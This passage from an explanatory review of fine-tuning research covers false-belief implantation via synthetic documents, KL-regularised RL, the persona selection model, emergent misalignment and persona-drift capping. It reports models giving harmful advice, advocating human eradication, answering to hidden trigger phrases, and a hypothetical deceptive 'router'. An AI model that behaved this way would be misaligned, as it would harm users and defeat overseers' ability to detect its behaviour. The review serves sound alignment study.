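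Nutter and colleagues also tried the document tag that Slocum and colleagues had used. In directly trained versions of Qwen3-14B, it roughly halved the average estimated chance that famous fictional entities were real, from 52% to 26%, and that made-up ones were real, from 59% to 28%. But it lowered scores on the behaviour scale by 13 points. Combining the tag with grafting brought the two chances down to 16% and 10%, but lowered behaviour scores by 10 points compared with grafting alone. Slocum and colleagues had found that the tag weakened belief only slightly, but they measured answers about a claim, not how often a model showed a behaviour.

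The stage at which a model is trained on the documents seems to matter most. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the animal welfare documents mixed with ordinary web text, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. The resulting model put the probability that the documents' invented entities were real at about 95%, but its average for unrelated made-up entities was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model not trained on the documents. Training an assistant directly on the documents raised this average by around 30 points.

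A test on Olmo 3 32B gave a similar result. Parameter changes learned before post-training barely changed the final assistant's gap between real and made-up entities (70 points, down from 72). Those learned after any stage of post-training reduced it to 42–49 points. Nutter and colleagues think that direct training interferes with what post-training taught the assistant, an explanation that fits both experiments.

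### Putting the claim in the prompt

Training on invented documents causes less drift if each document comes with a prompt that already states its claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, call this prompt-conditioned synthetic document fine-tuning. They wanted one model that would act on any false fact a researcher put in a special field of its prompt, without a new training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on nearly 500,000 documents about 1,025 facts, most of them false. They placed the relevant fact in that field before each document and computed the loss only on the document.

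They then gave the model the "real or fictional" test with the field absent, and compared it with 25 models that had each been trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, with no fact in the prompt. These are the average chances that each group of entities is real:

| Model | Real entities (%) | Famous fictional entities (%) | Invented entities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
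| Trained on one false fact | 96.3 | 6.3 | 34.3 |
| Prompt-conditioned | 95.8 | 0.9 | 11.6 |

The prompt-conditioned model was trained on about 50 times as many documents as each single-fact model and drifted much less. A likely reason is that the model could predict much of each document from the fact in the prompt, so storing the claim in its parameters helped less. This can't be the whole explanation, because Slocum and colleagues' longest disclaimer also summarised the false claim, and it failed. Sutradhar and Roger used many facts instead of one, which makes reading the prompt more useful than memorising. They also mixed in ordinary questions with the original model's own answers. When they left these out, the model often asserted the false facts even when the field was empty. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, caused the same problem.

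The training also weakened some of the model's internal signs of disbelief. When a false statement was in an ordinary system prompt rather than in the special field, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared about five times as often in the original model's internal states as in the trained models'.

Drift for famous fiction averaged 6% here after ordinary single-fact training, compared with 52% in the work of Nutter and colleagues. The two teams used different model sizes and entity lists, but the difference in training documents is probably part of the reason. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on five false claims, the gap between real and made-up entities fell only to 67 points, compared with 31 when they trained it on the four behaviours. The 55% for Harry Potter comes from one model and one type of training data, so it is a poor guide to how much drift to expect in general.

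### Why ordinary models know that Harry Potter is fictional

Pretraining data contains novels, fan fiction and plot summaries that describe Hogwarts without mentioning that it is invented. If training on 40,000 documents with disclaimers can make a model treat the claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane as true, something must keep pretraining from making it treat Hogwarts as a real school in Scotland. Researchers have tested some of the possible explanations only indirectly.

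Reviews, encyclopedia entries and interviews with J.K. Rowling all treat Harry Potter as a character in a book. A model could learn that he is fictional in the same way it learns that Paris is in France, from many documents that state or imply it. The fine-tuning experiments included no separate texts about their documents, only disclaimers inside the documents themselves.

This explanation is untested, because none of these experiments varied the amount of separate commentary, but two results support it. Slocum and colleagues found that making the synthetic documents more consistent with one another strengthened belief considerably, so text that contradicts a story should weaken belief in it. Penman also trained a model on the unlabelled documents while teaching it to match answers that described their contents as fictional. The model then treated the Sheeran claim as false in 95% of answers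 and the dentist claim in 100%. The training answers resemble encyclopedia entries about a novel, but they also resemble the test questions, which makes this an easier case than pretraining.

A model may recognise some fiction because it contradicts almost everything else the model has read, as flying broomsticks do. Slocum and colleagues tested this idea most directly, and found that implausible claims are harder to implant in a model and that disclaimers have more effect on them. But a detective like Sherlock Holmes could plausibly exist. Sutradhar and Roger included Holmes among 24 famous fictional entities, which the original model gave an average 0.2% chance of being real, so his own score can't have been above about 6%. The model must therefore have some way to recognise fictional characters other than implausibility.

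Novels have dialogue, scenes and access to characters' thoughts, so a model might learn their contents as true only in stories. Synthetic documents usually look like news or textbooks. Slocum and colleagues found that replacing real institutions with invented ones, or removing them, barely affected belief, which suggests that a document's apparent credibility has little effect on what models come to believe during this kind of training. But that experiment did not compare novels with news reports, which differ much more in form. A fair test would be to train one model on a claim told only through short stories and another on the same claim told only through news.

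Pretraining mixes real and fictional material, so telling them apart keeps lowering the loss. It no longer does so in a fine-tuning set that presents every invented company as real. In the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the truth direction never formed when the training data had no false examples. Sutradhar and Roger mixed in ordinary questions and answers, which also kept false facts from spreading beyond the special field. But neither experiment varied the proportion of fiction in pretraining.

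The model that read the invented documents before post-training showed almost no reality drift, so the order of training helps explain why a model's existing knowledge about Harry Potter survives. But the same model still treated the invented entities in its documents as real, so the order does not explain how the model acquired that knowledge.

Text about the novels seems the most likely main explanation, because it also accounts for plausible characters such as Holmes. If this is right, a model would have much lower confidence that a realistic novel was fiction when nobody had reviewed or discussed it, especially if nothing in the text identified it as a novel.

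The fine-tuning results may not carry over to pretraining. A typical run by Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, roughly 1/300,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and all of it supported one claim. Most of these experiments started from a finished assistant and trained only a small set of added parameters. During pretraining, a model encounters a novel once or a few times among trillions of other tokens, while it is still learning what the world is like.

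## What fine-tuning does to the range of possible continuations

A base model that receives a question may answer it, list three similar questions, or continue the text as a page from a homework site. Developers narrow this range with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Mathematically, the effect of both methods is fairly clear for the prompts used in training but much less clear for all other prompts, and researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does to the model's responses to those.

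### Chats as training documents

During supervised fine-tuning on chats, the loss often counts only the Assistant's words. For example, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) exclude the system prompt and the user's turns from the loss in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The model therefore learns to predict what follows the chat template, which in this data is always a reply from the Assistant. In the mixture formula, the template becomes an extremely strong cue to both genre and persona. Given the template, the model puts almost no weight on homework sites or forum arguments.

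A long prompt can have some of the same effect as fine-tuning without any training. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and let a base model continue the text. Fine-tuning makes the effect permanent, so the examples no longer take up space in the prompt.

But the learned cue can fail. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the template. The model closed the quotation mark and wrote the settings of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in that file. Even inside a chat, Claude Opus 4.5 continued with Python code when the user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder.

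Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the distribution of its training examples, with no explicit goal of staying close to the base model. With unlimited examples and training, the base model would stop affecting the response to the prompts in those examples. In practice it matters a great deal, because training starts from it and usually stops after relatively few examples.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

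In reinforcement learning, the score for a reply, called its reward, can come from a second model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that if training only maximised the average reward, the ideal result would be a model that always gave the single highest-scoring reply. Less extreme losses of variety had already appeared in translation, summarisation and story generation.

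A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving the base model. Training then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{base}),$$

and the best possible model for a given prompt is

$$\text{new}(y) \propto \text{base}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\text{reward}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

- $y$ is one complete continuation of the prompt.
- $\text{base}(y)$ is its probability before reinforcement learning. In practice the starting model has often already had supervised fine-tuning.
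- $\text{new}(y)$ is its probability afterwards.
- $\text{reward}(y)$ is its score.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A small $\beta$ makes it cheap to depart from the base model.
- $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over all continuations, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one continuation to another cannot improve the total. This requires $\text{reward}(y) - \beta \log(\text{new}(y)/\text{base}(y))$ to be the same for every $y$, and solving for $\text{new}(y)$ gives the formula. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential term as the evidence.

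Suppose a prompt about a missing laptop has two possible continuations, a thriller-like one with base probability 0.9 and a plain one with base probability 0.1. If the plain one's reward is higher by 1, fine-tuning multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Factor in favour of the plain continuation | Thriller | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 77% | 23% |
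| 0.25 | 55 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

At $\beta = 0.25$, for instance, the plain continuation has a weight of $0.1 \times e^4 \approx 5.46$ and the thriller has a weight of 0.9, so the thriller's probability is $0.9/6.36 \approx 14\%$. That probability never reaches zero, and even at $\beta = 0.1$ the thriller would still turn up about four times in 10,000 runs.

In practice, the odds can be far more lopsided. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than $10^{43}$.

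If two continuations have equal rewards, however, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model for any value of $\beta$. Suppose the plain continuation has an accurate version with base probability 0.06 and an inaccurate one with 0.04, and both receive the same reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, fine-tuning has made the thriller very unlikely, but 40% of the plain answers are still inaccurate, the same share as in the base model.

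*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0, the objective no longer refers to the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps declining without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

The formula describes the optimum, which real training may not approach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says that an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early. In the experiments it cites, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model at the same distance from the base model, but did no better on what the reward model was supposed to measure.

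Any new distribution over the same continuations fits the formula for some choice of reward, so the formula doesn't prove that reinforcement learning only selects among things the base model could already do. We can use the formula to calculate how far a given reward shifts the odds, but not to tell whether the network makes that shift by reusing existing mechanisms or building new ones.

The formula's most important limitation is that it doesn't cover prompts that never appear in training. It applies to one prompt at a time, and an untrained prompt has no reward to put into it. Fine-tuning can still affect these prompts, because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on prompts about missing laptops can therefore change what the model writes about shipwrecks, whereas in a table with a separate row for each prompt, the untrained rows would keep their base probabilities.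 Predicting such side effects requires a theory of how fine-tuning generalises.

### The persona selection model

The best-known theory of this kind is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues, who work at Claude's developer Anthropic, set out in February 2026. It has three main premises:

1. **Pretraining teaches many personas.** Because the network learns to simulate characters of many kinds, it has a range of hypotheses about what a character called the Assistant might be like, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones.
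2. **Post-training refines one of them.** Each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant. Hypotheses that predicted the reply gain weight, and hypotheses that predicted something else lose it.
3. **The refined persona's traits predict behaviour.** To guess how the system will act in a new situation, ask what a character with those traits would do.

After post-training, the model still has a distribution over personas, which a prompt can shift further. For example, a prompt that contains many examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant obeys them. Under the theory, post-training can also teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a software tool, which the network learns as something the Assistant knows how to do.

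Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the Assistant has a 98% probability of being a careful programmer, 1.9% of being a careless one and 0.1% of being a malicious one. Suppose also that these characters put an unrequested security hole in their code 1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. After updating on three examples of such code, the probabilities become 0.4%, 55% and 45%. If the user had instead asked for insecure code, and all three characters were equally likely to comply, the examples would provide no evidence about the Assistant's character, so the probabilities would not change.

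### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues and colleagues recount, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated human eradication. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on prompts far outside that task. They have since produced it with incorrect advice, reinforcement learning, and even data that looks harmless.

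The persona selection model explains the result as the network updating towards a malicious or sarcastic Assistant. This explanation is rather flexible, since it could also have fit a much weaker effect. If the careless programmer in the example also left security holes 50% of the time, the probability of the malicious one would end up at only 5%. Marks and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a model learned to use archaic bird names and then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. The explanation has less room for adjustment here, because old bird names are much better evidence of an old author than insecure code is of a malicious one.

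Changing what the training examples imply about the Assistant also changes the side effects of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but rewrote the users' messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The broad misalignment then no longer appeared in their standard tests. Developers now use a version of this method called inoculation prompting, in which an instruction in the training prompt presents the bad behaviour as acceptable or expected.

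The misalignment had not completely disappeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they wrapped those questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

The gap was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chats. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from models whose training data was 90% insecure code.

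| Model | Ordinary questions | Same questions, answer requested as a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

If a single Assistant character had turned malicious, the malice should have appeared in both columns. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only when a prompt resembles the training data. The persona selection model allows for this because it doesn't assume that the Assistant is one consistent character. But it then needs a further account of which cues bring out which character.

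Some of the cues make little sense as evidence about character. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, plus 3,000 ordinary examples. All the training prompts included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked the models their name, using the answer format of the 90 examples. When the question didn't include the instruction, most of the models rarely or never answered "Hitler", whereas models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the question included it, the models answered "Hitler" almost every time. They also gave that answer at substantial rates after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rate varied a lot between training runs. The wording of the instruction seems to have become a trigger, almost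 regardless of its meaning.

### Features shared with the base model

If fine-tuning selects a persona, the network should already represent that persona before fine-tuning starts. Wang and colleagues looked for such a representation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into separate features, on the base version of GPT-4o. The feature that most strongly pushed the original chat model towards misalignment responded, in pretraining documents, to quotes from morally questionable characters. They called it the "toxic persona" feature and found that it became more active in the misaligned models.

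This is the most direct evidence for selection, because the same feature appears in pretraining documents and controls the model's behaviour after fine-tuning. But an autoencoder trained on a base model is biased towards features that model already has, so it is poorly suited to finding features that fine-tuning created.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions encoding personality traits form early in pretraining. Adding these early directions to the finished assistant's internal state still changed its behaviour. The Assistant Axis, a direction associated with being an AI assistant, already exists in base models too.

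*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes read emotion from base models as accurately as from instruction-tuned ones, though fine-tuning rearranged the representations. The paper presents this as support for the persona selection model, but it is weaker evidence, because a network could use knowledge of emotions from pretraining to build an entirely new character.

### Complicating evidence

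Assistants also do things that no plausible character would. Marks and colleagues mention models that answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its reasoning, answered that this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues think the network is trying to simulate a sensible Assistant and doing it badly, like an author who gets a fact wrong. They may well be right, but their theory is hard to refute because it can attribute any odd behaviour to poor simulation.

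Other observations count against the strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning is just conditioning a predictive model on new evidence. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message that said a coin flip would decide the Assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem of a kind the Assistant likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. Pure prediction would not produce this preference for heads, because the Assistant's likes don't affect how a coin lands, and they have even less bearing on a passage where the user is speaking.

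Fine-tuned models also contain some features that their base models lack. These often relate to refusals, false information or the chat template, and they made up under 1% of all features in one study that Marks and colleagues cite. Even a small share could matter a lot, and Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to judge how much new learning these features represent.

They doubt that their theory is complete partly because a network might contain a simple "router", a mechanism outside any persona that decides which one to use. For example, suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers trained it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up. The system would be deceptive even though neither character lied, and studying Alice's personality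 would not reveal the deception.

### The case for rewriting

The opposing view starts from Lin's point that fine-tuning writes "new regularities and avoidance patterns" into the model's weights. This alone doesn't count against selection, since changing the persona must also change the weights. The two views disagree about whether fine-tuning mostly redirects mechanisms the base model already had or builds new ones.

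Emergent misalignment has other explanations too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes it to narrow fine-tuning eroding the model's earlier safety training, an explanation that requires no malicious persona. Domingues and colleagues note that the competing explanations make different predictions, but that nobody can yet test them against one another because each rests on a different mix of data, models and training methods.

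To make comparison easier, they built a benchmark of 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They applied it to eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that every bad dataset brings out the same villainous character. Different datasets may bring out different characters, but the results could also mean that each dataset produces its own mixture of habits.

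*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to explain by selection alone. The researchers fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how far this behaviour spread to others. After a standard statistical transformation of the percentages, the rate on the new subject followed nearly the same straight line for all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of regularisation mostly moved a model along the line.

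Training only three early layers gave a steeper line than training only the last three, in all ten pairs of subjects. So once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, less of it spread when only the late layers were trained. The examples were the same in both cases, so they carried the same evidence about the Assistant's character. If the spread depended only on that evidence, the choice of layers should not have mattered. For sycophancy, the choice made little difference, and the habit spread almost completely either way.

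### What heavy reinforcement learning might change

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. Networks that started from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. Marks and colleagues expect language models to behave differently because these models already have a flexible way to simulate people pursuing goals, and because most post-training trains them to do things a helpful person might do. Adapting this existing ability is simpler than building a separate mechanism for pursuing goals.

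This argument weakens as training grows longer and its tasks become less like human work. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that reads industrial sensors and runs hundreds of factories at once, for which no character in the training data is much of a guide. They also say the theory did not seem to predict less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is only their impression.

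The penalty formula supports the same conclusion. With a tiny $\beta$, a modest reward can make a reply likely even if the base model gave it an extremely low probability. In practice, a model is rewarded only for replies it produces, so training has to begin with behaviour that the starting model shows at least occasionally. But each round of training makes new replies more likely, and a long series of small steps could end far from anything in the pretraining data.

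### Telling selection from replacement

Misbehaviour after fine-tuning fits both accounts, so separating them takes experiments on which they disagree.

| Experiment | Expected if fine-tuning selects | Expected if it builds new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Change which traits go together in the pretraining documents, then fine-tune in the same way | The side effects change to match the documents | The side effects stay much the same |
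| Disable the features that appear only after fine-tuning | The Assistant's character mostly survives | Much of it disappears |
| Train on a combination of traits that no person or character in the corpus has | Learning is slow, or drifts towards a familiar type | Learning is about as easy as for a familiar combination |
| Reword a cue from the training prompts without changing its meaning | The behaviour still appears | The behaviour weakens or disappears |

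The fourth experiment is the easiest. The Hitler models responded to both an instruction and its opposite, which suggests that wording can matter more than meaning. The first experiment would be the most informative, because it changes the supposed cause directly. Researchers could, for example, pretrain a small model on documents in which only present-day hobbyists use archaic bird names, and then fine-tune it on those names. If selection is right, the model should then say that the United States has 50 states. Training models on stories about well-behaved AI is a looser version of the same test.

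Mixed results are quite likely, because both accounts could be right about different stages of the same model's training. Most current evidence for selection comes from short fine-tuning runs on finished assistants, which leave little time to build anything new. The strongest reasons to expect replacement apply to much longer reinforcement learning.

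## How much of the base model's behaviour remains after fine-tuning

Researchers can compare a base model with its fine-tuned version to see how much changed, whether fine-tuning mostly selects old behaviour or builds new behaviour. The result depends heavily on what they measure. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes a 100-token reply about taking two medicines together, and the base model would have chosen the same token at every position except one, where the fine-tuned model wrote "not". The models agree on 99% of the tokens but give opposite advice.

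Fine-tuning changes some aspects of a model's behaviour far more than others, so no single percentage can express how much of the base model remains. Token choices, writing style, the stability of the Assistant persona and truthfulness need to be measured separately.

### Token choices

The best-known comparison of token choices comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023). They gave 1,000 requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B and had it always write its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same text, including the chat model's response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%. Two other pairs of base and fine-tuned models of similar size gave similar results.

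The tokens that changed most were words like "However", "cannot" and "Here", which organise a reply or begin a refusal. Factual words mostly stayed the same. In one answer, the base model's top predictions included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed's size. The differences also shrank as a reply went on. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise reports that most of the change is in the first few tokens.

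This design makes agreement likely. By the fiftieth token, the base model is continuing a question followed by 49 tokens of an assistant's reply, which is very strong evidence about the genre. The 77.7% therefore measures how well a base model continues an assistant's reply that is already under way, not how often it would have started one. This would also explain why the differences fade. Although only 7.8% of tokens fall outside the top three, that is about eight in a 100-token reply, and any one of them could change the rest of the text.

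The 2023 figures describe small models that are now old. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, the base model's probabilities were nearly identical to those of one trained version at more than 83% of positions, and to those of the other at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

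The team then inserted a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's solutions, which gradually raised accuracy to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy again. A model can therefore keep almost all of its token probabilities and still become much better at mathematics. The changed positions mostly involved tokens that were already plausible under the base model, which fits the view that this kind of training selects among existing continuations.

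### Is fine-tuning superficial?

Lin and colleagues took their result as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more fine-tuning, which should not happen if the model only has to learn a format.

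Part of this dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it through the length of a computer program:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ on task } T \ge \delta\},$$

where the program $P$ can use a model with parameters $\theta$. Its length includes any prompt, training examples or extra parameters it needs. If a very short program can get a high score $\delta$ out of a base model, the model must already contain most of what the task requires.

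Without adaptation, three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score, whereas the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. By this measure, post-training mainly makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

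It also raised the best score the researchers could get, from 58.4% to 82.8% for a smaller model, SmolLM3. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the model's post-training data included the training problems for this test. Still, the hypothesis seems more convincing as a claim that adaptation needs little information than as a claim that fine-tuning can't improve a model's abilities. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a 1-billion-parameter model, which learned the form of an answer from very little supervised data but kept improving at reasoning during reinforcement learning.

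### Style

Fine-tuning can make a stylistic feature more or less common. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B each write ten essays of about 1,000 words, then counted em dashes and markdown features such as headings, bullet points and bold text.

| Version | Words | Markdown features | Em dashes | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
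| Base | 8,186 | 28 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Instruct | 9,241 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The sample is very small. If both versions used em dashes at the same rate, all four would still appear in the base model's essays about 5% of the time, and more often if em dashes tend to cluster within essays. The drop in markdown is clearer, though a few heavily formatted essays could account for much of it. Ministral's instruct version did the opposite, adding headings and lists to its answers.

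OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words on the same kind of task, while eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 (range 0.33 to 17.12). When told not to use markdown, GPT-4.1 dropped headings and lists but still used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words. In another run, an explicit ban on em dashes only reduced its rate to 3.86. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was similar at first (9.09) but fell to 0.19 when it was told to avoid markdown.

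Freeburg proposes that pretraining on text full of markdown gives models a weak habit of using dashes to mark boundaries, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning amplified this habit while Meta's removed it. The study tests only the second half of this explanation. OpenAI has not released the base version of GPT-4.1, so its fine-tuning may have amplified the habit, left it unchanged or reduced it. The later GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 em dashes per 1,000 words, so the habit is evidently not hard to change.

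### The Assistant Axis

A fine-tuned model usually answers as the Assistant, but it can still play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how firmly three models stay in the default role: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked for a direction in each model's internal states that separates the Assistant from everyone else:

1. They had the model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. With five system prompts per character, this produced 1,200 answers for each.
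2. A second language model judged whether each answer was in character, and the team discarded those that were not.
3. They averaged the model's internal state over the remaining answers to get a vector for each character.
4. They collected another 1,200 answers in which the model behaved normally, averaged those too, and subtracted the mean of the character vectors.

The result is the Assistant Axis,

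$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}},$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is an average internal state. A model's position along $v$ at any moment indicates how much its state resembles its usual state as the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues also analysed the character vectors without using the Assistant's answers, because any two groups of answers would produce some difference vector. They found the direction along which the characters differed most. Reviewers and consultants were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and the order of the characters was almost the same in all three models. The default Assistant fell very close to the reviewers' end, and the direction was similar to the Assistant Axis. The difference between the Assistant and characters such as bards and ghosts is therefore a major part of how these models represent characters.

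The researchers fed the instruct version's answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same main directions in both versions. They also added the axis to the internal states of two base models while these completed openings such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the Assistant end led them to describe more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. This suggests that the Assistant inherits much of its character from helpful people in the pretraining data, and that the association with being an AI is added later. The axis came from the fine-tuned models, so the experiment shows that base models can use this direction, but not that it was already their main way of distinguishing characters.

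*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), supports the idea that models already contain many personas. They brought out different personalities by switching off some of a model's parameters, without training any. But they used examples of each personality to decide which parameters to switch off, so some of the information about the personalities came from outside the model.

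Lu and colleagues then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the Assistant end. Emotional confessions, demands that it describe its inner experience and requests for a particular literary voice moved it away. This looks a lot like genre inference. A message asking what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out" resembles the opening of a science fiction scene more than a support request, and a fitting reply would come from a character in that scene.

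Harmful replies were more common further from the Assistant end. In one conversation, Qwen's reply to a simulated user who was developing delusions about AI consciousness included "You're not losing touch with reality." Drift doesn't always cause harm, though, since an angel persona is about as far from the Assistant as a demon persona.

**Capping.** To reduce drift, the team set a floor on the model's position along the axis:

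$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position and $\tau$ is the floor. If the floor is 5, the formula leaves a position of 7 unchanged and raises a position of 2 to 5 by adding $3v$ to $h$. The team applied the formula at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

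Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen hedged instead of encouraging the delusion.

The harmful prompts had worked 65–89% of the time across the three original models, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of roughly 26–35%. The researchers also used the same kinds of test to choose the best of many settings, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new tests. None of the four ability tests measured fiction or role-play, where we would most expect capping to reduce performance, because it pushes the model away from playing characters. The tests used open models run without extended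 reasoning, so current commercial assistants may drift more or less than these did.

### Truthfulness, stage by stage

Base models score lower than chat models on TruthfulQA, but this could be because they lack the knowledge or because they fail to use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing truth probes with the answers of six base models and their post-trained versions. The table shows $d'$ for the answers. It is 0 if a model's preference for "True" over "False" doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, and negative if the preference tends to be stronger for the false ones. The maximum here is 4.54.

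| Statements | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted facts | OLMo 2 7B | 1.79 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Assorted facts | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.41 | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| Assorted facts | OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.61 | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Negated statements | OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

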